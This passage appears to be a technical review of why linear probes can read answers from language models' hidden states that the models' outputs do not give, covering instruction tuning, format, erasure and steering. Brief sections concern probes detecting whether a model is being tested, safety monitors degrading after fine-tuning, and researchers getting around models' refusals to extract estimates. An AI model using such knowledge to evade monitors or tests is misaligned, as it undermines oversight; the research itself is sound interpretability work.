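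Some studies measure only the probes' accuracy or only the model's. Du and colleagues' probes averaged 89.5% on the base model and slightly more on the tuned one, but their comparison leaves out the models' own accuracy on these statements. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) measures only the models' answers. On one kind of factual question, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 and the tuned version 0.59. The paper concludes that the tuned model forgot facts, but without a probe it can't rule out that the hidden states still contain facts that no longer reach the answer.

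### Five matched pairs on a grammar test

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used test sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one to leave (object control), and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is (subject control). The test has 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, with equal numbers of both patterns.

Lu and colleagues measured three accuracies on the choice between the two people:

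- The model's answer is the option with the higher probability, averaged over a question format and a paraphrase format.
- The output-layer readout is the accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer.
- The best probe is the highest score of any linear probe, over all layers and several combinations of the tokens for the two people and the verb.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after instruction tuning, and the gap in percentage points between the best probe and the model's answer. Lu and colleagues added the Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B pairs for a shorter analysis without the output-layer readout.

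| Model | Model's answer | Output-layer readout | Best probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.4 → 51.0 | 70.8 → 66.7 | 93.8 → 83.3 | 34.4 → 32.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.8 → 77.1 | – | 98.6 → 95.8 | 27.8 → 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3 → 51.0 | 68.8 → 58.3 | 81.2 → 62.5 | 24.0 → 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.8 → 70.8 | – | 95.8 → 75.0 | 25.0 → 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.2 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 58.3 | 60.4 → 66.7 | 4.2 → 19.8 |

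Instruction tuning narrowed the gap in four model pairs and widened it in one. This is hard to guess from the abstract, where Lu and colleagues write that tuning harms the models' answers more, in percentage terms, than their encoding. In Qwen3 0.6B, the answers lost 14.1% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11.2%. But because the probe started from a higher accuracy, it lost more percentage points (10.5 against 8.4), and the gap shrank slightly. In both Llama models the probe lost more in both percentage terms and points, and in Qwen3 1.7B the answers improved.

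Most of these changes are hard to distinguish from noise. The 95% confidence intervals for individual accuracies are 23 to 42 points wide, and the largest change in any gap is 20.8 points. Intervals for the changes themselves could be narrower, because both versions of a model were given the same sentences. Even so, the gap for Qwen3 0.6B changed by the equivalent of only one sentence.

The probe scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose the best combination of layer and token using the same sentences they used to measure its accuracy. The best of 20 independent probes guessing at random on 48 sentences would typically score about 63%. Gemma's probes scored 60.4% and 66.7%, which is weak evidence that its hidden states encode the answer at all. The accuracy of its own answers was also close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Gemma pair, the only one of the five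 in which the gap widened, is therefore the least informative.

Many of the probes for subject control had learned individual verbs. Lu and colleagues retrained them without sentences containing a given verb, then tested them on that verb. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 50.0% for the base version of Qwen3 0.6B and from 90.3% to 47.2% for the tuned version. In the Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma pairs, it fell to between 8% and 31%. Subject control probes passed only in the tuned Qwen3 14B, with 97.2% accuracy on unseen verbs, and the study did not include a base version of that model. Probes for object control passed in every model tested.

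The study's largest gap is on subject-control questions, where the tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 25.0% and its best probe 90.3%. The base version scored 70.8% on these questions, but tuning raised the model's score on object-control questions from 37.5% to 58.3%. These figures imply that the base model named the sentence's subject in 32 of 48 cases, while the tuned model named the object in 32 of 48. Much of the apparent loss is therefore a change in which person the model tends to name.

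Two other formats average over both orders of the options, which removes any preference for an option based on its position. In these formats, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 53.1% and 55.2%, and the tuned version scored 50.0% and 56.2%, so tuning barely changed its scores. The tuned Qwen3 14B scored 91.7% and 93.8%, compared with 79.2% in the original formats, so most of its 20.8-point gap depended on how Lu and colleagues asked the question.

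### Does tuning move the answer to a later layer?

Lu and colleagues also report that the layer at which the model can use the information shifts about ten layers later with instruction tuning. They copied hidden states at one layer from one sentence into another and counted how often this corrected a wrong answer. To remove the general effect of disturbing the model, they subtracted the correction rate for states copied from sentences the model had answered wrongly.

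In two base models, copying worked best at or near the layer with the best probe. In two tuned Qwen3 models, it worked best ten layers after the best probe. The best probe was at layer 16 in the 0.6B model, and copying worked best at layer 26. In the 14B model, those layers were 17 and 27.

Only Qwen3 0.6B appears in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Its most effective layer for copying moved six to eight layers later, from 18–20 to 26. The rest of the ten-layer distance between that layer and the best probe comes from the best probe moving two layers earlier. The copying results, however, concern subject control, for which the tuned model's best probe was at layer 19, only seven layers before the most effective layer for copying. The base model also answered only 7 of the 24 subject-control questions wrongly, so copying had few answers to correct. A shift to later layers is plausible,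 but one matched pair is weak evidence that tuning generally causes such a shift.

### Information that only the tuned model uses

Tuning can also make a model's answer depend on information that the base model leaves unused. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz paired sympathetic and condemning accounts of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

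A linear probe at the last token distinguished the two kinds of account with 92.0% accuracy in the base model and 96.5% in the tuned one. The effect on the answer was very different:

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, % | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Average rise in the logit difference from a sympathetic account | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
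| Cosine between framing and answer directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The last row gives the cosine between two directions. One is the difference between the average hidden states for sympathetic and condemning accounts, and the other is the difference between the output layer's weight vectors for "Yes" and "No". A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles. In the tuned model they are partly aligned, so a more sympathetic account moves the hidden state towards "Yes".

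An intervention supports this for the tuned model. Replacing the contributions of ten attention heads with their averages cut the effect of framing from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to random heads barely changed it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how the model reads out the framing but not whether the framing is present.

The base model's result is harder to interpret. The narrow confidence interval implies that its logit difference typically changed by only about 0.6 between two accounts of the same event, compared with about 14 in the tuned model. The framing may have had little effect on the base model, or the model may not have processed the prompt as a yes-or-no question. Testing it on yes-or-no questions about other subjects, in the same format, could help distinguish these explanations.

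A model can be sensitive to framing without judging accurately. A consistent judge might give the same verdict on both accounts of an event, so the tuned model's use of the framing could make its judgments worse. The experiment shows that tuning leads the model to use information that a probe can read, but it has no correct answers, so we can't compute the gap between the probe's accuracy and the output's.

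### The same models on two judgments

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two judgments that have correct answers. Post-training made the models' answers worse on one judgment and better on the other.

In the first task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Linear probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often gave more evidence of AI authorship for the human texts. Laubrock measured this with a quantity from signal detection theory:

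d′ = (μ_AI − μ_human) / σ

Here μ_AI and μ_human are the average strength of the model's evidence for "AI" on the two kinds of text, and σ is how much that strength varies within each kind. A general tendency to answer "human" does not affect d′, because it lowers both averages equally. A miscalibrated threshold, which explained much of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, therefore can't make d′ negative.

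Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. If the evidence follows bell curves, a fall from 0 to −0.34 would mean the model ranks a random AI text above a random human one about 40% of the time instead of 50%.

The second task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones. Probes at the last prompt position had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this, so tuning narrowed the gap on this task.

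In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the change on authorship came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, and the results suggested that the change came from weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, copying hidden states between checkpoints transferred the change only at positions after the text, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer. These results suggest that tuning changed how the model gathers information for its answer, well before the output layer.

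A training experiment by Laubrock shows how easily tuning data can change the direction of the effect. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data improved the model's answers on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but inverted them on the chat messages. On those messages, the answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. Tuning had apparently taught the model to use cues that work for news but are misleading for chats.

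### Tool names and the cost of writing an answer

The largest change in a gap comes from Wu and colleagues' work on tool calls. A model receives a request and a list of software tools, and must write the right tool's name. The readout compares the last layer's hidden state just before the tool name with the average hidden state for each tool. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Base: written answer | Base: readout | Tuned: written answer | Tuned: readout |
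|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 75 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 61 | 95 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 82 | 90 | 53 |

Instruction tuning reversed the gap in all three pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, the readout scored 72 points higher than the model's written answers before tuning and 18 points lower after it. Almost all of the change came from the written answers. The sample sizes differ, with 300 requests for each base model and 200 for each tuned one, but that can't explain a reversal of this size.

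The readout is a weak probe because it uses only averages from a few examples, and a better one might have done at least as well as the tuned models. Its success with the base models is also poor evidence that they had chosen a tool, since the hidden state may just reflect the topic of the request. A text encoder given the request but not the list of tools identified the right tool 81% of the time.

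The base models score low largely because they have to write the tool's name. In a separate test on 150 requests, Wu and colleagues applied the output layer to the last hidden state of the base Gemma 3 4B and compared only the first tokens of the candidate tools. With this method, which is much like letter scoring, the model picked the right tool 49% of the time, only 4 points below the readout's 53%, while chance was about 29%. When the model had to write a name, it seldom wrote the candidate that the output layer ranked highest.

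Wu and colleagues found that supplying the opening of the expected answer did not help the two Gemma base models they tested, but it raised the base version of Qwen 3 4B from 58% to 80%. The readout from that model's last layer achieved 62%. A base model can therefore outperform this readout when given a suitable prompt.

A gap can also mostly close during pretraining. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* followed OLMo 3 32B as it learned to report which of nine sentences the researchers had altered in its hidden states. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe scored 98.3% and the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model, before any instruction tuning, the scores were 99.1% and 89.6%. These results come from altering the sentence at layer 0, the setting most favourable to the model's answers. When the researchers altered it at layer 6, the same base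 model scored only 37.7%.

### The missing test on general knowledge

None of these experiments compares knowledge probes with letter scores in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model on a test like MMLU. Park and colleagues ran their eleven multiple-choice tests on two instruction-tuned models. The closest matched comparison at the answer position uses Yan and colleagues' reworded logic puzzles. On those puzzles, post-training roughly halved the gap between the probe and the label logits in Qwen3.5-4B but barely changed it in the 9B model.

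A direct test would score the four letters at the answer position in both the base and tuned versions. It would also fit a separate probe to each version's final hidden state, starting from that version's own output rows. Both versions should get the same prompt, and the tuned one should also answer in its chat template, so that a change of format isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

MMLU, with about 14,000 test questions, is large enough to measure the change in the gap. If accuracies are near 74% and errors are independent, the 95% margin on that change would be about 1.5 points either way, compared with about 25 points for 48 questions.

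## How can fine-tuning for an output format hide information from a linear probe?

Fine-tuning for an output format can hide an answer from a linear probe by moving the answer to another token position or by changing how the hidden states encode it. But it can't hide which option the model chooses at the position where the model writes that option's letter, because the rows of the tuned model's output matrix for the option letters are themselves a linear probe on the final hidden state, and they reproduce every choice. A probe that misses the model's answer either reads a different position or layer, or its training failed to find a good rule.

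This guarantee covers only the answer the model gives. If a base model's hidden states hold a better one, fine-tuning could destroy that extra information without changing any of the model's answers.

| What happens to the answer | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It moves to a later token | Probe the later position | Observed |
| Its direction changes | Refit the probe | Observed |
| It becomes a combination of features | Use a nonlinear probe | Possible; known from a board-game model, but not as a result of fine-tuning |
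| Format features swamp it | Rescale the entries, add training data | Possible; format can mislead probes, but evidence that format tuning causes this is lacking |
| Fine-tuning erases it | All the other tests fail | Partly observed, in small models after very long fine-tuning |

An experimenter should first find the answer position, then refit the probe, rescale the entries and add data. A nonlinear probe should be tried last, because a flexible probe may compute an answer that the model has not computed.

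### The answer moves to a later token

Suppose a base model completes the silicon question with "D" right after "Answer:", while its tuned version writes "The correct answer is D". At the last prompt token, the tuned model predicts "The", and the letter comes four tokens later.

The model then uses the final hidden state at the end of the prompt only to predict "The". Later tokens get information from earlier positions through attention, which uses the vectors that enter each layer and never the last layer's output. Training on this format therefore does not directly keep the letter readable in that final hidden state. Earlier layers at the same position may still carry the answer, because later tokens can use their outputs.

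*My Answer is C* provided early evidence that a model's answer can move away from the first token of its reply. Wang and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options in a different order. The highest-scoring option at the first token differed from the option in the written reply 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals caused only part of the mismatch. Asking the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it.

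First-token scores sometimes reflected the prompt rather than the model's written answer. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer C, Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token scores favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers varied much more. *Look at the Text* also found that written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose first-token choices matched its written answers.

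Even when the first token is an option letter, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows how rigid the opening of a reply can become in a much newer model, Gemma 4 31B. On GSM8K, the tuned version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. It solved about as many problems when forced to start with a less likely token, so its first token does little to determine its answer. In the base version, forcing the 20th most likely token lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 55.3%.

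These studies did not use probes, so they don't show whether a probe could still find the answer at the original position. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing logits, which are linear readouts of the final hidden state. The information could still be read from the logits at the original position in one experiment, but not in another.

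The first experiment tested P(True) as implemented in lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates how confident a model is in its answers. This version uses only the probability of the token "True". Three Qwen3 models were usually about to write an option letter instead of "True" or "False", and on MMLU the two words together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less. The probability of "True" distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance on MMLU, and worse than chance on TriviaQA.

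Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the average AUROC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. Moving to a later position, after a supplied opening, worked about as well (0.632 and 0.868). So the models' judgment was linearly readable even where they were about to write something else.

In the second experiment, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. The same three models usually answered the quoted question before giving a number. At the first position, their scores for the five numbers predicted a reader's success no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.493. The average rose to 0.615 when Guo and colleagues supplied the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about". These scores came from the models' own output rows, so a trained probe might still have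 found the forecast at the first position.

To test whether an answer has moved to a later token, the experimenter can probe the token just before the answer letter in each reply. Supplying a fixed opening, such as "The correct answer is", puts that token at the same place in every reply, but it may change the answer. If the model explains its reasoning before giving the letter, the probe may simply read that explanation. Success at the later position doesn't show that the answer was already present at the end of the prompt.

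### The answer's direction changes

An answer can stay equally readable while the direction that encodes it changes. Suppose the hidden states for two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal size, and a probe reads along the line between their centres. If fine-tuning rotates this line by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps a share

cos θ

of the original separation. A rotation of 30° keeps 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. At 90°, the frozen probe is at chance. A refitted probe follows the rotation and stays at 0.90 throughout.

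Ravulapalli and Chadha compared both kinds of probe during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Each prompt listed names with their assigned tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. The probe fitted on the base model fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%.

Refitting therefore recovered 7.8 of the 15.0 points, or about half the loss. The other half could be due to the hidden states losing information or to the information becoming harder to read linearly. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their comparison can't distinguish a rotation from a loss of information. In another measurement during training on a coding reward, the refitted probe showed no clear trend, although the model's own accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. That training rewarded working code, so the result is only indirect evidence about tuning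 for an output format.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found a clearer case of changed directions. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, personal data and other safety-related features in two instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models further with small added matrices. The frozen probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. In a sample of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

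Duan also repaired the frozen probes without labels, by learning a map from the model's hidden states after fine-tuning back to its states before fine-tuning on the same prompts. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. If the information had disappeared, neither this map nor retraining should have restored the probes so well.

A frozen probe can still work after the direction it relies on changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17–34° in the instruction-tuned versions, and by 30–35° in versions trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the main test, the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027.

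A probe measures only one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its score. In the versions trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos therefore recommends testing a probe directly instead of inferring its accuracy from the angle.

The choice of token position may explain why performance dropped more for Duan's probes. Tsatsos used plain text without a chat template and averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, where the model is about to start its reply and training on replies is likely to have a stronger effect.

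### The answer becomes a combination of features

Refitting a linear probe can't help if the answer depends on how two features combine, as in the earlier example of two-entry states where A is correct when the signs agree:

| State | Answer | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | 1 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | −1 |

A linear probe predicts A when v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + b is positive and B when it is negative. The two A states have scores v₁ + v₂ + b and −v₁ − v₂ + b, and the two B states have scores v₁ − v₂ + b and −v₁ + v₂ + b. Each pair adds up to 2b. To get all four states right, the A sum would have to be positive and the B sum negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

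A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four right. For example, the rule "answer A if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" misses only (−1, −1). A nonlinear probe that can multiply the entries gets all four right, because the product h₁h₂ determines the answer.

Training on two output formats could produce such a case. Suppose the model must judge whether a statement is true. In one format, A means "true" and B means "false", and in the other, the letters are reversed. The first entry is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 for the first format and −1 for the second. The correct letter is A when the two entries match.

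A linear probe can still read the truth of the statement and the format separately, but not the letter. Training on only one format would not cause this problem, because the format entry would never change and the truth entry would determine the letter.

Because the output layer is linear too, this route can hide the model's choice only in an earlier layer or at another position.

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, is a real example. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes did poorly at identifying whether a square was empty or held a black or white disc, but two-layer nonlinear probes did much better. In an untrained network, nonlinear probes barely improved on linear ones, so the probes' flexibility alone doesn't explain the difference in the trained one.

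*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes could read the board when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), probes with these labels scored 90.8% at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

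Whether a disc is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whether that player is black. These two facts combine in the same kind of way as in the four-state example. When a linear probe fails, the experimenter should therefore also consider whether the model encodes the answer under different labels.

Othello-GPT did not acquire this encoding through fine-tuning. Evidence is lacking that format tuning creates such combinations in language models. The clearest advantage of a nonlinear probe in a reasoning model, on AIME 2025, was based on only two failed problems.

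### Format features swamp the answer

Even if a linear direction for the answer exists, a probe can miss it when features of the output format vary much more strongly. The features that cause this problem differ between questions, such as whether the model is about to refuse or open with a greeting. If every reply has the same format, the probe's offset can absorb the constant shift in the hidden states.

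Suppose a probe computes the average states for A and B from 50 questions of each kind, then scores new states along the difference between the two averages. One entry of each state is 1 for A and −1 for B. A second entry, which encodes a format feature, is randomly 10 or −10.

The averages differ by 2 in the answer entry and, by chance, typically by about 2 in the format entry. On a new question, the answer entry contributes 2 or −2 to the score, and the format entry contributes 20 or −20. The format entry therefore determines every prediction, so the probe is only about 50% accurate.

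Rescaling both entries to 1 and −1 solves the problem. The chance difference in the format entry shrinks to about 0.2, so the answer entry determines the prediction on every question. Without rescaling, the experimenter would need far more data. With 40,000 questions, the format entry would typically contribute about 1 and the answer entry 2.

Logistic regression is less vulnerable because it can learn to give the format entry little weight. But real hidden states contain a few very large entries. When Tsatsos measured the cosine between the base and successor directions without rescaling the entries, these large ones made it vary from 0.63 to 0.99 in one model, depending on which prompts were in the training set. Tsatsos therefore rescaled every entry before training a probe.

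Rescaling won't help if format predicts the label in the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is being tested. When all the tests looked like benchmark questions and all the ordinary requests were casual, format alone allowed nearly 100% accuracy. More examples of these two kinds would not have solved the problem. The researchers instead added tests in casual wording and ordinary requests in benchmark style, so that a probe could no longer succeed by recognising the format.

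### Fine-tuning erases the answer

When a tuned model stops giving an answer, its hidden states often still hold the information. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that instruction-tuned models decline to answer, such as those about sensitive statistics for occupations. They got around the refusals to obtain the models' estimates, then trained linear probes to predict these estimates from hidden states for a neutral sentence that only named the occupation.

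For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's estimates was around 0.7 for most of the statistics and above 0.9 for some. Probes trained on the base models sometimes worked about as well on the tuned models, but they transferred less well for political figures and invented names.

The estimates are not established facts, and a probe could predict some of them from more general features, such as how well an occupation pays. Even so, the results show that instruction tuning can stop a model from stating an estimate that a linear probe can still predict from its hidden state.

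Training a model to keep a word secret can have a similar effect. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), probes sometimes identified the secret word almost perfectly even though the output layer did not rank it highly. But the examples of each word came from only four fine-tuned models, so the probes may have recognised traces of the fine-tuning rather than the word itself.

Even unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, may leave that knowledge in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder at each layer to generate the removed answers from the hidden states, and concluded that current unlearning methods mainly stop the output from using the knowledge. Such a decoder can find answers that a multiple-choice probe misses, but it may also supply part of the answer itself. In some of the tiny networks in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), restoring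 the original offset in the output was enough to make the network detect a suppressed feature again.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked small transformers long enough to see the hidden states change too. They first trained the models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several equivalent spellings, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these spellings.

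The models soon stopped producing the other half of the spellings, but a linear probe could still identify symbols in them. The probe's accuracy began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training update. Updates in a consistent direction add up, so after t steps they move the weights in proportion to ηt. Random updates partly cancel, so their total grows only as η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a consistent change happen three times sooner and a random one nine times sooner. The models' output followed the first pattern, and their hidden states followed the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated random updates, not continued training against the abandoned spellings, slowly degrade the representations.

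The probe's eventual failure doesn't prove that the model erased the information. Luo and colleagues fitted the probe at each checkpoint using only the retained spellings and tested it on the abandoned ones, so it would also fail if the model now encoded the two kinds of spelling differently. Training a probe on the abandoned spellings could help distinguish these explanations.

Other measurements do suggest a real loss. The models became worse at using abandoned spellings in the context to predict what came next. At the latest stage, one model relearned three of the four levels of the grammar more slowly than a new model learned them from scratch. But slow relearning alone doesn't establish a loss, because relearning had begun to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect.

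A small transformer trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, showed a similar delay. Well before the 100th fine-tuning step, it had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. Retraining it on both languages before that deterioration restored its French almost immediately.

Luo and colleagues also tested a change of output format in existing language models by fine-tuning two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on Python code with a single style of indentation or string formatting. The representations changed later than the output only in limited cases, and the experiment did not use linear probes.

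Erasure can also affect only linear probes. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) lists several methods designed to make a concept unreadable to linear classifiers. Refitting a linear probe or giving it more data won't recover the concept afterward, but a nonlinear probe may.

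## Can the extra information be brought into the model's output?

Extra information can sometimes be brought into a model's output. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA by 17 points by editing hidden states to follow a knowledge probe. Fine-tuning has closed larger gaps. But both methods use labelled answers, so their success doesn't show that the model already had the right answer. Steering, which adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question, has usually corrected few errors.

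### How KAPPA edits a hidden state

Park and colleagues call their method KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment). It uses a knowledge probe and a prediction probe from the same layer. At the last token of the prompt, each probe computes one score per option from the hidden state h:

k = W_K h + b_K

p = W_P h + b_P

The knowledge scores k estimate which option is correct, and the prediction scores p estimate which one the model will choose. KAPPA replaces h with the nearest state h′ whose prediction scores equal k:

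h′ = h + W_Pᵀ (W_P W_Pᵀ)⁻¹ (k − p)

The change is a weighted sum of the prediction probe's rows, because any part at right angles to those rows would make it larger without affecting the prediction scores. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between the rows.

Suppose h is (3, 1, 1, 4) and there are two options, A and B. The prediction probe reads the first two entries, so its scores are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the model will choose A. The knowledge probe reads the last two entries, so its scores are 1 for A and 4 for B. KAPPA changes the state to (1, 4, 1, 4), which gives B the higher prediction score.

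In their main experiments, Park and colleagues made a much larger change than this. They set the prediction scores to 30 times the knowledge scores when editing one layer, and to 10 times when editing three or six consecutive layers. They also repeated the edit at every token the model wrote. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fixed vector is the average difference in hidden states between prompts completed with a correct option and prompts completed with an incorrect one.

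| Model and test | Unedited | Fixed vector | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 3 layers | KAPPA, 6 layers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ age | 59.9 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ age | 83.2 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
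| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 63.5 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

At its best setting, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap between the model and the probe for Llama on TruthfulQA, but only 25% for Qwen 2.5. These percentages are slightly inflated because they come from whichever number of layers scored highest on the test questions.

The edit often failed to change Qwen 2.5's output, raising the model's agreement with its probe on TruthfulQA only from 61.8% to 67.3%. Later layers may have undone much of the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) measured such fading directly. The effect of steering a model along a probe's weights at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but the effect of steering a range of layers reached the output. Qwen 2.5 also improved as KAPPA edited more layers, but Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 73.5% with three layers to 65.5% with six.

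KAPPA had little effect on free-form replies. Qwen 2.5's accuracy rose by 2.5 points on TruthfulQA and 0.2 on BBQ's age questions, and fell by 0.9 on GSM8K. The probes had learned to choose between listed options, and these prompts listed none, so it is unclear what the knowledge scores meant for these replies.

### Does the edit release an answer or supply one?

If KAPPA's edit works perfectly, the model chooses whatever the knowledge probe, a trained classifier, chooses. The same edit could use scores from a classifier given only the wording of the options, and the model would then follow that classifier. The rise on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show that Llama already had an answer it wasn't using.

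The GSM8K results for Qwen3 14B support this objection. The probe was less accurate than the model, so when KAPPA at one layer raised the agreement between them from 63.5% to 73.8%, the model's accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

If KAPPA helped a model use its own knowledge, the edited model might also combine that knowledge with the probe's prediction and outperform the probe. This did not happen on the six tests that Park and colleagues chose for their large gaps, where neither Llama nor Qwen 2.5 scored more than 0.2 points above its probe.

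KAPPA's knowledge scores come from the model's own hidden state, and the experiment shows that the later layers can use this information once it lies along the right directions. But the update is a linear map plus a constant, and its numbers come from probes trained on labelled questions, so KAPPA in effect inserts a small trained layer into the model. Other evidence is needed to show that the model had worked out the answer.

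### Steering with a fixed vector

A fixed vector is the same for every question, so adding it to the hidden state can't give the model the information a probe finds about which option is right on a particular question. If the later layers were linear, adding the vector would have much the same effect as adding a constant to a label's score. This can still help when the model has a general bias.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct received 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Its written replies flagged 65 of these hazards and missed 79. A linear probe distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

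Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between two numbers that measure different things, 98.2% and the model's 45.1% detection rate. The probe's accuracy at that layer was 96.3% and the model's was 70.3%, a gap of 26 points. Even this gap overstates the difference, because Basu and colleagues identified warnings by searching the replies for keywords such as "call your doctor", which missed replies that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A better search reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39.

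The probe's score is also weak evidence of medical knowledge. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that only recognised where a message came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of its success could come from vocabulary and style.

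To steer the model, Basu and colleagues took the difference between its average hidden states for detected and missed hazards. They added this vector at layer 23 and compared its effect with that of a random vector.

| Strength | Vector | Misses corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected minus missed | 5 (6%) | 5 (8%) |
| 1 | Random | 7 (9%) | 7 (11%) |
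| 5 | Random | 3 (4%) | 9 (14%) |
| 10 | Detected minus missed | 19 (24%) | 4 (6%) |

At strength 1, steering did no better than the random vector. At strength 5, steering produced a net gain of 10 detections, while the random vector produced a net loss of 6. The direction therefore seems to matter at higher strengths, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. They also don't report how many harmless messages the steered model wrongly flagged. A vector that made the model more cautious about everything would also correct misses, so the 24% may overstate the benefit.

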